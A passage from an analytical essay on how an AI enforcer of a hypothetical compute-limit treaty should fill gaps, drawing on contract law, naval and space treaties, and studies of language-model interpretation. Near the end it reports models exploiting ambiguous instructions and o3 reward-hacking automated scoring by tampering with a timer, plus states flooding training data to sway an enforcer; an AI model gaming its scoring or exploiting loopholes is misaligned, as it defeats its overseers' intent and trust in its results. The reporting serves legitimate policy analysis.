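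- A court that copies what most parties would have agreed sets the rent at about $4,000, whoever sues.
- A court that applies a penalty default rules against whoever drafted the lease. If that was the landlord, the rent is $3,000.
- Under the pro-defendant default, a tenant who sues to get the property pays $5,000, and a landlord who sues to hold the tenant to the lease gets $3,000.

The landlord never hoped for more than $5,000, so cannot reasonably complain about that amount. The tenant may think it is too much, but can drop the claim.

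Courts have occasionally enforced an incomplete contract on the terms preferred by the party trying to get out of it. In *Ontario Downs v. Lauppe* (1961), a seller had agreed to sell 16 acres of a 450-acre property in California for $50,000, without settling which 16. The seller backed out and the buyer sued. The court let the buyer enforce the sale for whichever plot the seller picked, but would not choose a reasonable plot itself. Ben-Shahar admits that such rulings are fairly rare. In *Walker v. Keith* (1964), a Kentucky lease could be renewed for ten years at a rent "to be agreed upon", and the court refused to enforce the renewal. Both sides had told the trial court what rent they wanted, so the court could easily have let the tenant stay at the landlord's figure.

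Ben-Shahar thinks the right rule for a gap depends on why the term is missing. If the parties left it out to save time, a court should supply the usual term. If one party could easily have cleared up the point and did not, the court should rule against that party. He reserves the pro-defendant default for points on which the parties tried to agree and failed, or which they left for later agreement. Further training clearly belongs in that group, but merging does not, since A and B never disagreed about it. If B's engineers had thought of merging and kept quiet, a ruling against B would fit better. An enforcer that followed Ben-Shahar would therefore need to know what the negotiators had in mind, as well as what they wrote.

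Robert Scott, another American contract scholar, thinks courts should not complete such agreements. According to Ben-Shahar's summary, Scott studied a sample of cases about indefinite contracts, many of which the courts had refused to enforce, and concluded that the parties often seem to prefer a vague agreement to a more precise one they could have written. They expect to settle the rest informally, each treating the other fairly as long as the other does the same. A court that imposed a compromise would interfere with that. Ben-Shahar replies that his rule is for cases where the informal approach has already failed. He adds that people who write the agreed parts in legal language presumably want those parts to bind them.

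Scott's argument is persuasive for states when applied to the open term, but much less so when applied to the rest of the agreement. States already rely heavily on reciprocity, and A can respond to B's further training with its own. But if one open point made the whole treaty unenforceable, B could also ignore the cap, and A would lose what B had already conceded. Ben-Shahar notes that treaty negotiators settle a treaty article by article and expect agreed articles to stay agreed, and that treaty law accepts binding agreements to agree. An enforcer could follow both scholars by enforcing the cap strictly and leaving further training to the two governments.

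### A shared limit and an exchange

B refused to count any further training, so the pro-defendant default leaves its data centre running, as the permissive default does.

The two rules can give different results if the talks went another way. Say B had offered to count further training beyond the first 5 × 10^25 operations on each model, A had held out for counting all of it, and the final text did not address it. B's developer now trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then trains it further with another 9 × 10^25. On A's version, the total is 1.8 × 10^26. On B's version, only 4 × 10^25 of the further training counts, so the total is 1.3 × 10^26. That is still over the cap, so the enforcer can act on terms that B itself proposed. A permissive enforcer could not, because the text contains no such rule. If the developer had stopped after 6 × 10^25 operations of further training, the total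 on B's version would be exactly 10^26 and the enforcer would do nothing, although the total on A's version would be 1.5 × 10^26.

If A's developer does the same and B complains, the enforcer should apply the looser limit to A too, even though A asked for the strict version. Holding each defendant to its own proposal would bind A more tightly than B and punish the state that wanted more restraint. A offered the strict version only as a rule for both states, and a defendant always does best under the looser limit. Both states are therefore held to the laxest version that either would have accepted.

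B may protest that it never agreed to anything, because A rejected its offer. Ben-Shahar concedes that the defendant's consent to its own terms is partly a fiction, though less of one than its supposed consent to a compromise it had rejected. This probably won't satisfy governments that think only their actual consent can bind them. The treaty would need an article allowing the enforcer to rely on each side's last offer.

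An exchange is different because the two states want opposite things from the open term. Suppose the treaty also provides for twelve inspections a year of B's data centres, at A's expense, but leaves the fee open. A offered $2 million an inspection and B asked for $6 million.

If B shuts the inspectors out and A goes to the enforcer, A can have its twelve visits at B's price, $72 million a year. If A cancels the visits to save money and B goes to the enforcer, B can hold A to them at A's price, $24 million a year. An enforcer that split the difference would charge $48 million in both cases, which neither state had accepted. Under the pro-defendant default, whichever state makes the claim gets the inspections on poor terms, so it has a reason to settle on a fee in between. The default can therefore keep an exchange going, even though it adds almost nothing to a shared limit.

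### When doing nothing is an answer

B's data centre keeps running while the enforcer declines to rule on further training. Judge Gilbert Guillaume drew the equivalent conclusion about nuclear weapons in *Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume* (1996), reasoning that if the law gives no guidance in extreme self-defence, "States remain free to act as they intend". On this view, a *non liquet* has the same effect as the Lotus principle, under which states may do whatever the law does not prohibit.

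Bedjaoui, whose vote had decided the matter, rejected this reading. In *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, Bedjaoui (1996) writes that the Permanent Court gave a green light in 1927 because it found no red one, whereas the Court in 1996 could not give a signal either way. He denied that states could take the Court's uncertainty as permission. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, Shahabuddeen went further, holding that, at least in a case of this kind, a state acts unlawfully unless international law authorises the act. He also thought the Court could and should have answered the question one way or the other.

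Bedjaoui is right about the law, but without a ruling B still has to decide whether to go ahead with the training, and it will. The absence of a ruling still has some value for A. A remains free to object, and if the two states later agree that further training counts, B can't say the enforcer had approved its existing models.

The enforcer should also word its refusal narrowly. Higgins pointed out that the 1996 formula left open the possibility that a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons even in breach of the laws of war, which no nuclear power had claimed. An enforcer that announced it could not say whether B's conduct was lawful might likewise cast doubt on rules that were clear. It should specify that its refusal covers only further training and that the cap still applies.

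A also knew that the treaty had no clause on further training, and signed it because it preferred this treaty to none. It therefore has little reason to complain when the enforcer doesn't supply the clause. This answers the objection fairly well when the gap is deliberate, but it doesn't work for merging, where A never had the choice.

The enforcer could also order a pause. The Statute of the International Court of Justice allows the Court to indicate *provisional measures*, which protect each side's rights until it decides the case. The Court asks whether the claimed right is at least plausible and whether there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. In 1976 it refused to stop a Turkish ship from surveying a disputed part of the Aegean seabed, because the survey did no lasting damage. In 1973 it had told France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand. France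 denied that the Court had jurisdiction and went on testing. B couldn't carry on so easily if the enforcer controlled the power supply.

A pause suits AI training reasonably well. B's developer can save the model and resume later, so it loses chip time but not the work already done. The enforcer might even let the run finish and keep the model locked away, if the treaty gave it that power. However, a court's provisional measures last until it gives judgment, and an enforcer that has declined to rule will never give one. Without an end date, the pause becomes the ban that B refused. The treaty would have to authorise the pause expressly, limit it to perhaps thirty days, and name what happens next, such as talks or referral to a human body. It could also make A pay for the delay if the talks don't go its way. English courts usually require a similar promise of compensation from a party seeking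 a temporary injunction. If the idle chips cost B $10 million a day, a thirty-day pause would cost A up to $300 million, which would discourage A from requesting one without good reason.

In 1996 the Court held unanimously that states have an obligation to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring those talks to a conclusion. It drew this duty from Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than inventing it, though Guillaume feared that the Court had gone beyond the question. Thirty years later the nuclear powers still have their weapons. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear bombs, sued several of them in 2014 for failing to negotiate. In 2016 the Court dismissed the three cases that went ahead, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

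A duty to negotiate needs a deadline and a penalty for ignoring the duty. Ben-Shahar reports that when parties have agreed to reach a further agreement later, American courts increasingly expect them to make an honest effort to do so, and may award some compensation for wasted expenses if one of them does not. An AI enforcer could easily check whether one side's delegation turned up and answered the other's proposals, but it would have more trouble telling whether that side meant to settle.

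The treaty must also specify what happens to the pause if talks fail. B gains by stalling if the pause then ends, and A gains by stalling if it continues until the parties agree. The pause on further training should end, because A signed without the clause it wanted. A longer pause on merging is easier to defend, because neither government had considered merging when it signed.

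## Can a machine tell what a silence means?

An enforcer that fills a gap from the treaty's purpose has to work out what A and B would have agreed. An enforcer that applies only what they did agree has to recognise that they disagreed about further training. Language models are surprisingly good at working out what parties would have agreed, at least with commercial contracts. There is much less evidence on whether they can recognise that the parties disagreed.

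### Hiding a clause

Gap-filling is hard to test because nobody knows the right answer. The parties didn't write it down, and once they are in a dispute, each has a reason to remember the negotiations in its own favour. Arbel and Hoffman avoided this problem by taking signed contracts, hiding a clause, and asking readers to predict from the rest what the clause provided.

They started with three contracts from American court files. One was between a talent agency and the rapper Polo G, who was to receive a fee of $40,000. They changed the names and invented a dispute in which the artist slips and falls shortly before the concert and has to cancel. Readers had to decide whether the agency could still claim its commission, and chose from four answers:

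- no, because without a show there is no fee to take a commission from
- no, because a medical emergency cancels all payments
- yes, in full
- yes, but only in part, such as half.

The third answer was right, because the hidden clause gave the agency its commission whatever the reason for the cancellation, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Another section offered a hint by providing that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission, but it did not settle how much the agency would get. The other two contracts concerned a law firm whose client settles a claim without telling the firm, and a tea company that refuses to pay for bottles its supplier made after receiving a forecast.

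With four answers to choose from, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time, and 77 law students did slightly better. Forty-eight lawyers and judges, with a median of 18.5 years in practice, were right 59% of the time. Six language models, which had the contract but no web access, were right 88% of the time. The weakest model scored 70%, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, made no mistakes.

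A follow-up question was about a detail of the hidden clause, such as what would cost the agency its commission. People answered both questions correctly about 26% of the time and the models 54%. On the bottles contract, the models got the first question right in 84 runs but the follow-up wrong in all of them. In 81 of those runs they chose the price printed in the contract's first section, although the hidden clause let the supplier charge the current market price, or the cost of materials plus storage. The compute treaty also has one conspicuous number, 10^26, and a model asked how much further training B may do could easily give that number as its answer.

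### Ordinary deals and unusual ones

The models might have been relying on what such contracts usually provide, so Arbel and Hoffman ran the test again without showing them the contracts. Accuracy fell only to 68%. The models did just as well on the law firm's contract without reading it, but on the artist's contract they did barely better than chance. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and a third from the wording of each contract.

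They also rewrote each contract to favour the other side and kept the questions the same. The models should have changed their answers, but they often still gave the conventional answer, and their accuracy dropped to 60%.

Three contracts are too few to generalise from, so a larger test used 119 commercial contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. The models recovered the hidden clause 87% of the time. Two of the models had finished training before most of the contracts were written, and they did no worse on those contracts, so they weren't simply remembering the text. Accuracy was 98% on promissory notes, which follow a standard form, but 61% on promises to cover the other side's losses, which parties tend to negotiate individually.

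The mistakes also clustered. Fifteen contracts accounted for about three-quarters of them, and all six models missed the same five. Each of those five clauses reversed what the market or the law would normally provide. One, for example, let a company pass on its licence to anybody without asking the owner. Across the whole set, the models were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause was conventional and 60% when it was not. (A model did this sorting, so the split is only approximate.)

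Another test asked yes-or-no questions about which side should win a dispute. On the disputes that the other models had mostly failed without seeing the contract, showing a model the contract raised its accuracy from 26% to 49%. The text clearly helped, but an enforcer with that accuracy would do no better than guessing on hard yes-or-no questions.

### From contracts to treaties

Arbel and Hoffman suggest that their method could also work on treaties, and some missing treaty clauses would probably be easy to supply. Many arms control treaties let a party withdraw after three or six months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Given a few of these treaties, a model could supply the same clause in a new one.

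No such convention exists for merged models. Companies sign promissory notes every day, but there are hardly any treaties like the compute treaty to learn from. The enforcer would lack much of the general knowledge that helped the models succeed, so the 60% for unusual terms is a better guide to its likely performance than the 88%. Even 60% may be too high, because the unusual contracts were still familiar types of agreement, namely leases, licences and loans.

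The text of a treaty may also contain less evidence of what the parties meant than the text of a contract. The parties to a contract trade one clause against another, so a high price may show that the seller has taken on more risk. States often make these trades outside the treaty. B might have accepted inspections because A promised, in a separate agreement, to sell it more chips. An enforcer reading only the compute treaty would then misjudge how much B cared about inspections.

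Contract law generally tries to give the parties what they intended, but under the strict test for implied terms in a treaty, correctly predicting their intent is not enough. Even if the enforcer knew that A and B would have counted merged models, it would still have to show that the treaty needs that term.

If researchers repeated the experiment with existing treaties, a model might remember the hidden clause instead of working it out, because the texts are public. New treaties are too rare to fill the sample. Researchers could instead ask experienced diplomats to negotiate invented treaties in private, then hide clauses in the finished texts. The diplomats would have to draft the treaties themselves, because the method assumes that the clauses fit together for reasons the parties had. Arbel and Hoffman warn that this assumption may no longer hold once AI agents write the contracts.

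### When there was no agreement to recover

Arbel and Hoffman say their test shows little about what they call true gaps, which are terms on which the parties disagreed, would have disagreed, or did not want a court to decide. Every contract in the experiment had a hidden clause that both sides had signed, and the model could not answer that the parties had left the matter open. A model that could never recognise a disagreement could therefore have scored 100%. Such a model would also predict a term about further training for A and B, and any prediction would be wrong because they had not agreed on one.

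Jonathan Scher's *Beyond Words* (2026) is the closest thing to a test of whether a model can recognise an open question. Scher took eight cases from an American appeals court and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal text in each was ambiguous. The model disagreed with the court in four. However, GPT-4 Turbo is now a very old model, and a result from only eight cases is statistically compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. An ambiguous text also isn't the same as a text on which the parties failed to agree.

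Courts may be a poor standard. In a 2010 experiment by Ward Farnsworth and two colleagues, people's preferred policy heavily influenced whether they judged a legal text ambiguous. A state that wants to win a dispute may likewise find the treaty clear.

With the negotiating record, the task becomes much easier. A capable model can search thousands of pages and find A's proposal and B's refusal. The trouble is with what the record omits. Delegates settle things in corridors and on the phone, and the record may show only that A withdrew a proposal. A might have given up because B objected, or because A's lawyers decided that the text already covered the point. (A state could also plant misleading documents for the enforcer to find.)

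If several models split on what a silence means, that shows only that the question is hard for models, not that the parties disagreed. Models may disagree about a term that the parties settled in an unusual way, and they may all agree on a term that the parties disputed. On two of the five contracts that every model got wrong, all six gave the same wrong answer.

A better test would add contracts or treaties whose negotiators confirm that they left a point open, and would allow "no agreement" as an answer. It should report separately how often a model invents an agreement and how often it overlooks one, because an enforcer that invents agreements is much more dangerous to B than one that overlooks them.

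### What models do with an unclear rule

An enforcer will interpret an unclear rule even if its designers don't tell it how. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 56 rules adapted from principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. Five openly available models judged whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations complied with each rule. They judged 1,000 conversations against all the rules, then 5,000 against the five rules that caused the most disagreement.

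They measured disagreement by entropy. If a fraction p(y) of the judges gives the verdict y, then

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The entropy of the five models' votes is zero bits when all five agree, about 0.72 when one dissents, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two very vague rules, one of them about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one model dissented in over 85% of conversations.

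These numbers look worse than they are, because a conversation counts as a disagreement even if only one of the five models dissents. If each model independently gave an odd answer about one time in eight, at least one would dissent in roughly half of the conversations. The models are also well behind the best ones now available. Still, an enforcer gives one verdict at a time, and a one-in-eight chance that another reasonable model would have decided differently is high for a decision to shut down a data centre.

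He and colleagues also tested whether the models favour narrow or broad readings. They told each model to read a rule narrowly, keeping to its words, and then broadly, according to its purpose. Where the two readings led to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict the model had reached without either instruction. All five models tended towards the broad reading. It dominated completely on a rule about minimising existential risks for humanity, and a treaty on dangerous AI is likely to contain a similar rule.

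Without instructions, the models often gave verdicts furthest from those of restrictive methods such as the omitted-case canon, an American rule that a matter the text does not cover stays uncovered. The Supreme Court applied much the same idea to the airline ticket in *Chan*. An enforcer without instructions may well already fill gaps according to a treaty's purpose, so designers who want a permissive default can't get it by leaving the instruction out.

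Models do not always read rules broadly, however. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to American federal judges. The judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, but GPT-4o was not. It was strongly affected by precedent, and attempts to make it judge more like a human failed. This is a kind of formalism, though following precedent is different from preferring a treaty's letter to its purpose. Given a thick legal file, GPT-4o stayed close to the law in it, while other models read a one-line rule broadly. The compute treaty is more like the one-line rule, because it is short and has no precedents.

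He and colleagues tried twelve methods of instructing models on how to read the rules. Most made the models agree more often on some rules, but the best method differed from rule to rule. On the rule about humanity's benefit, all but one reduced agreement overall.

Rewriting the rules helped even more. After a model reworded five troublesome rules, one model applying all twelve methods came close to giving the same verdict under each. On a rule about minimising threats to humanity, the average entropy fell from 0.41 to 0.03. But another attempt turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand that every response include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Verdicts on that rule would agree because a song or rhyme is easy to check for, but nobody had wanted the rule. If A and B used a model to polish their treaty, they would have to check that it had made their meaning clearer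 and had not replaced it with something easier to judge.

### The same question in other words

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, because an insurance claim depended on the word's meaning. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, put the judge's question to a small open model, which answered that the installation could count. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model answered that it typically would not, even though the added question favours neither side.

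This was one small model and one sample of its output, and Waldon and colleagues present it only as a demonstration. They also report that when the scholars Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT the judge's question 100 times, it gave a plain yes 68 times and a qualified answer 32 times. Someone would also have to word the question for an enforcer. "Does the merger exceed the cap on a training run?" and "Is merging a training run, and if not, what is it?" are both fair questions, and A and B would each want to choose which one is asked.

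The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested this sensitivity on a much larger scale, with 2,000 rewordings of each of five legal disputes. He concluded that models' judgments depend heavily on the phrasing, on how the researcher extracts an answer, and on which model is used. Arbel and Hoffman recalculated his results to see how often the verdict itself changed. GPT-4.1's verdict changed in at most 3% of the rewordings for two of the disputes, in 2 to 9% for a third, and in somewhere between 28% and 52% for the other two.

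These results give both sides some support. The model was stable on most of the five disputes, even though all of them came from hard appeals. Arbel and Hoffman add that in another part of Choi's study, the models' answers strayed from the average human answer about as far as a typical person's did. But when a question was close, the wording could decide the answer. An enforcer would meet close questions more often than a random sample of contracts suggests, because states rarely fight over points whose answer they can predict.

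*Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models with people on similar questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language, found at best a moderate correlation, and concluded that this was too weak for the stakes involved. But ordinary meaning differs from the parties' intentions, and the masking experiment shows that a model can do well at identifying those intentions.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that a method must both give consistent results and measure the right thing. For example, a perfectly conducted survey of cereal eaters would not reveal the temperature of the sun. They also argue that no experiment can prove a model's legal interpretation correct, because nobody has a true answer to compare it with.

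Hiding a clause is a good reply only where the parties had agreed on one, since the clause is then the true answer. There was never a clause on further training to hide, so the reply fails there. Grimmelmann and colleagues are also right that a persuasive opinion no longer proves that anybody reasoned carefully. A model can write equally fluent accounts of why the treaty's purpose requires B to stop and why it doesn't.

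Arbel and Hoffman would also leave the decision to a judge. They propose that each party submit a model's prediction as evidence, along with the exact question it asked the model, so that the other party can run a competing query and the judge can weigh the two. An AI enforcer that acted on its own prediction would go well beyond what their results support.

### Naming the model in advance

If each side can pick a model after a dispute begins, it will pick one that agrees with it. Arbel and Hoffman suggest a *choice-of-model clause*, which names the model in the contract, much as contracts already name the law that governs them. The clause should also specify the question and the tools and information the model can use. If the parties name a panel of models, they need a rule for ties, since the six models reached no strict majority on eight of the 119 contracts. A panel also gives less protection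 than it seems to, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

A and B would get the most useful result before signing. Both delegations could give the draft treaty to the chosen model and ask what it would do about each omission. They could also ask it for situations they had missed, which would leave fewer unforeseen gaps. There is a fair chance that it would mention merging.

Any gap they still left would be harder to explain as an oversight. Both states may have liked the model's prediction and seen no need to write it down, or B may have disliked it and kept quiet because raising the point might have prevented a deal. Arbel and Hoffman think the first kind of silence supports enforcement and the second needs separate legal treatment. B would probably speak up about further training, so the delegations would return to the issue they had failed to settle.

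Choosing a model version is awkward because a treaty may last for decades. Arbel and Hoffman would let a clause that names no version cover each new one, as contracts that refer to industry standards often do. For a treaty, that would allow a software update to change what B may do without B's consent. Freezing the model avoids this, but leaves the parties with an increasingly outdated model whose weaknesses they have had years to study.

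Naming a model also doesn't remove its maker's influence. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests shape language models, which makes them unreliable for judging meaning. The objection is stronger for a treaty, because the company that built the model may be based in A and compete with the developers in B that the model would judge.

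### How sure an enforcer must be

Let p be the enforcer's confidence that the term A and B would have agreed on prohibits what B is doing. Let W be the cost of wrongly enforcing and M the cost of wrongly abstaining. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and abstaining has an expected cost of pM. The enforcer should therefore act only when

p > W / (W + M)

If W is four times M, the threshold is 80%. The table shows what two levels of confidence allow.

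| Cost of wrongly enforcing | Confidence needed | At 88% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of M | 33% | act | act |
| Equal to M | 50% | act | act |
| 4 times M | 80% | act | abstain |
| 10 times M | 91% | abstain | abstain |

A confidence of 88% is enough until W is about seven times M, but 60% is enough only until W is one and a half times M. The lawyers in the masking experiment, at 59%, would do no better, so handing the same guess to human experts would not solve the problem, although they could at least ask the parties and wait.

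W depends on what the enforcer does. Shutting down a data centre for good costs far more than a thirty-day pause for which A pays compensation. An enforcer that was 60% sure might therefore be justified in ordering a pause but not a shutdown, if the treaty gave it the power to do either.

To use the table, the enforcer must know its confidence in the case before it, and average accuracy doesn't provide that. Where it rains on 12% of days, a forecaster who always predicts dry weather is right 88% of the time but wrong whenever it rains. The models in the masking experiment had a milder form of this weakness. They scored 87% on the larger set, but this combined 94% on conventional clauses with 60% on unusual ones, which implies that about 22 of the 119 clauses were unusual. If half had been unusual, the same models would have averaged about 77%, below the 80% threshold.

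The enforcer could report its confidence in each case, but someone would have to check that it was right about 80% of the time when it reported 80%. That check requires many cases with known answers, and one treaty won't supply them. Different ways of measuring confidence can also give very different results. In one of Choi's disputes, according to Arbel and Hoffman, the probabilities behind the model's first word implied that rewording the question changed the verdict at least 28% of the time, while its stated confidence implied at most 3.5%.

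Perhaps A and B would not have agreed on anything. Let q be the probability that they would have agreed, and r the probability that, if so, the enforcer has correctly recovered their agreement. The probability that enforcement is justified is then only q × r. With r at 88% and a threshold of 80%, the enforcer must be about 91% sure that the parties would have agreed. With r at 60%, it cannot reach the threshold even if it is certain they would have agreed.

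Based on the negotiating record, q is close to zero for further training. It is probably low for merging too, even though nobody argued about merging. B had just refused to count further training, and it would probably have refused to count merged models for the same reasons. If so, the enforcer would be predicting a term that the talks would never have produced.

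## How states would exploit each rule

If A and B know how the enforcer will treat merged models, they can plan their research around that rule. Each default rewards a different manoeuvre, and a state can carry out most of these manoeuvres without breaking the treaty.

### Building what the treaty leaves out

Under a permissive default, a state gains by moving its work into areas the treaty doesn't name and then making sure nobody names them, as navies did in the 1920s.

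After the First World War, five naval powers met in Washington to stop a race to build battleships. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) set strict limits on capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. It listed the ones each navy could keep, and the United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of nearly all the others. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

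The Washington Naval Treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, the smaller and faster ships that patrolled trade routes. It only limited each one to 10,000 tons, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. The gap was deliberate. The United States had tried and failed to extend the battleship ratio to other ships, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, while Britain thought it needed seventy cruisers to police its empire. Britain had asked for 450,000 tons of cruisers, according to an encyclopedia entry also titled *Washington Naval Treaty*.

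All three navies then built heavy cruisers. Between the treaty and April 1930, when they agreed on a limit, Britain and Australia laid down fifteen, Japan twelve and the United States ten. These ships carried guns of about eight inches, the largest the treaty allowed, and most displaced about 10,000 tons or more. Most wartime light cruisers were much smaller, so the ceiling had become the standard design. Developers under the compute treaty would have the same reason to plan runs of 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

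The powers tried to close the gap at Geneva in 1927 and failed, mostly because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers. Three American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend. In 1929 he sued them for more than $250,000 he said they still owed him. He probably had little effect on the talks, but the shipbuilders evidently thought it was worth paying to keep the gap open.

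EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* explains that the powers kept negotiating because the 1922 treaty did not cover every type of warship. The London agreement of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It allowed the United States eighteen heavy cruisers, Britain fifteen and Japan twelve. Britain and Japan had already laid down as many new heavy cruisers as these limits allowed.

The new limits could be exploited too. The London treaty defined a heavy cruiser as one with guns of more than 6.1 inches, so Japan designed large cruisers with fifteen guns of exactly that size, and replaced the guns with 8-inch ones after it left the treaty system. Japan had also started a small aircraft carrier, the Ryūjō, because the Washington treaty counted only carriers of more than 10,000 tons. The London treaty closed that loophole while the ship was still under construction.

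How much harm a gap in a treaty does depends on how well the activity the treaty leaves out can replace the one it names. The 1922 treaty was not a failure despite its gap, because it limited battleships, which the parties feared most, and a cruiser could not do a battleship's job. The compute treaty is in a worse position, because a model that reaches 1.8 × 10^26 operations through further training may be nearly as good as one trained in a single run of that size, or better.

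### Weapons in orbit

A gap in a treaty can stay open for decades. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but has no general ban on conventional weapons there. On 14 September 2026, Troy Meink, the US Secretary of the Air Force, acknowledged for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit. *U.S. Weapons in Orbit* (West, 2026) concludes that this does not in itself show a breach of the law.

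Officials have not disclosed what the weapons are, how many there are or what they can do. West reports that some independent analysts suspect they jam satellites rather than destroy them. She also points out that the technology is older than the public admission, since the Soviet Union was testing interceptors in orbit in the late 1960s.

The United States also plans to put missile defences in orbit under a programme called Golden Dome. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes the interceptors as satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while the missiles' engines are still burning. The system does not exist yet, but companies are competing to build it, and it could need thousands of these satellites (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026).

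PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press the 1967 treaty needs updating. Space weapons have been on the United Nations disarmament agenda since the early 1980s, but West says governments still haven't agreed on much. Each side tends to propose the ban that would suit it. In 2008, Russia and China offered a draft treaty against weapons in space. The United States rejected it, partly because nobody could verify compliance and it didn't cover weapons fired from the ground. In 2024, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Some of these objections were reasonable, so it is hard to prove that a state objected just to block a rule.

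Voluntary restraint can temporarily fill part of a gap in a treaty. The United States has not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, but Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* notes that the country has never put this restraint into statute. A permissive enforcer could not require a government to continue this kind of voluntary restraint.

The obvious defence is to define the regulated activity broadly. Article II of the draft superintelligence treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, for example, defines the methods used to create frontier models with a list that "includes but is not limited to" its examples. This makes it harder for a state to escape the rule by inventing a new method, but it also requires the enforcer to decide what else belongs on the list, which is the kind of judgement a permissive default was supposed to avoid.

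An expiry date would put more pressure on a state that blocks talks. If the compute treaty lapsed after three years unless both parties renewed it, B could not indefinitely keep both the gap on merging and A's restraint. But B might prefer to let the treaty lapse. The Washington treaty let any party leave after 1936 with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934.

### Agents that search for loopholes

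Finding gaps in the law used to take clever lawyers, but *Detecting Tax Evasion* (2016), by Erik Hemberg, Jacob Rosen and colleagues, automated some of that work for part of American tax law. In its simulation, taxpayers evolved chains of transactions that reduced tax without attracting an audit, while audit rules evolved to catch them. The simulation produced a known type of abusive tax shelter and showed that taxpayers can move to another scheme once auditors learn to recognise the current one.

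Language models can do something similar with ordinary instructions. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), Jio Choi, Mohit Bansal and Elias Stengel-Eskin gave models a goal and an ambiguous instruction that conflicted with it. Stronger models often chose a reading that served the goal. The models that did this reasoned explicitly about both the ambiguity and the conflict, so they had not misunderstood the instruction.

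The evaluation group METR found a cruder version in 2025 when it gave OpenAI's o3 research tasks with automatic scoring. In 39 of 128 runs on one set of tasks, the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. On a task that rewarded speed, it tampered with the timer. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no every time. Tampering with a timer is closer to cutting the wires on an electricity meter than to merging models, so the enforcer would treat most of this as a breach. But it is worrying that a model can know the purpose of a rule and still work around it.

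If one of B's agents exploits a loophole without orders, as *Treaty-Following AI* warns it might, B's government could truthfully say it had ordered nothing. The compute treaty should make B responsible for what its agents do, even without orders.

A and B could use the same search to improve the draft before signature, rewarding agents for each gap they find. But this works only for gaps that today's agents can find, and each delegation has an incentive to keep its best discoveries to itself. After signature, the state with the better model will usually find the next gap first.

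### Working on the enforcer's sources

B gains less from a missing clause if the enforcer fills gaps according to the treaty's purpose. Both states would then try to influence how the enforcer interprets that purpose, starting with the preamble. A delegation that would argue for weeks over an article may accept a vague preamble because it seems to bind nobody. A could add a reference to "the total computation behind advanced models", and B could respond with one to "each party's freedom to improve its existing models". The enforcer would have to decide which reference reflects the purpose the parties intended.

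States would have more room to exploit a rule that relies on later practice. Opponents of whaling passed a series of resolutions in the International Whaling Commission, and Australia cited some of them in its case against Japan as evidence of how the parties understood the whaling convention. In 2014 the International Court of Justice refused to treat them as an agreement on the convention's meaning, because many had passed without Japan's support. An AI enforcer should likewise count a statement as agreed practice only if both A and B have expressly accepted it.

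Influence can also come through commentary. The International Committee of the Red Cross's updated commentaries on the 1949 Geneva Conventions adopt the "external" reading of Article 1, which is common to all four conventions (Hill-Cawthorne, 2023, *Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions*). On this reading, states have duties concerning violations by others, including some duties to prevent or respond to them. The Committee's motives are humanitarian and it argues its case openly, but a language model can read a long commentary much more easily than it can notice that a government never endorsed it.

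A state can also cite records that nobody else can check. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from developing or testing space-based defences against missiles. The Reagan administration wanted to test such defences, and in 1985 it announced that the secret negotiating record showed an exception for new technologies such as lasers. Senator Sam Nunn read the record and concluded in 1987 that it did not support the claim. A and B should agree on a single sealed file of negotiating documents when they sign the treaty, and the enforcer should ignore anything either state produces later.

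Even if the file is sealed, states could use training data to influence the model that reads it. *Large Language Models and International Law* (Deeks and Hollis, 2025) warns that such models could become a "corruptor" of the law. Deeks and Hollis suspect that a model's answers depend more on how often a view appears in its training data than on who holds it. The views of scholars and campaigners might then outweigh the less publicised views of governments, although Deeks and Hollis say they don't have the data to prove this. Users also tend to trust automated answers. If models start to influence what people take the law to be, states will have an incentive to flood the training data with their preferred interpretations. Training a model only on United Nations documents would not stop them, because states write many of those documents.

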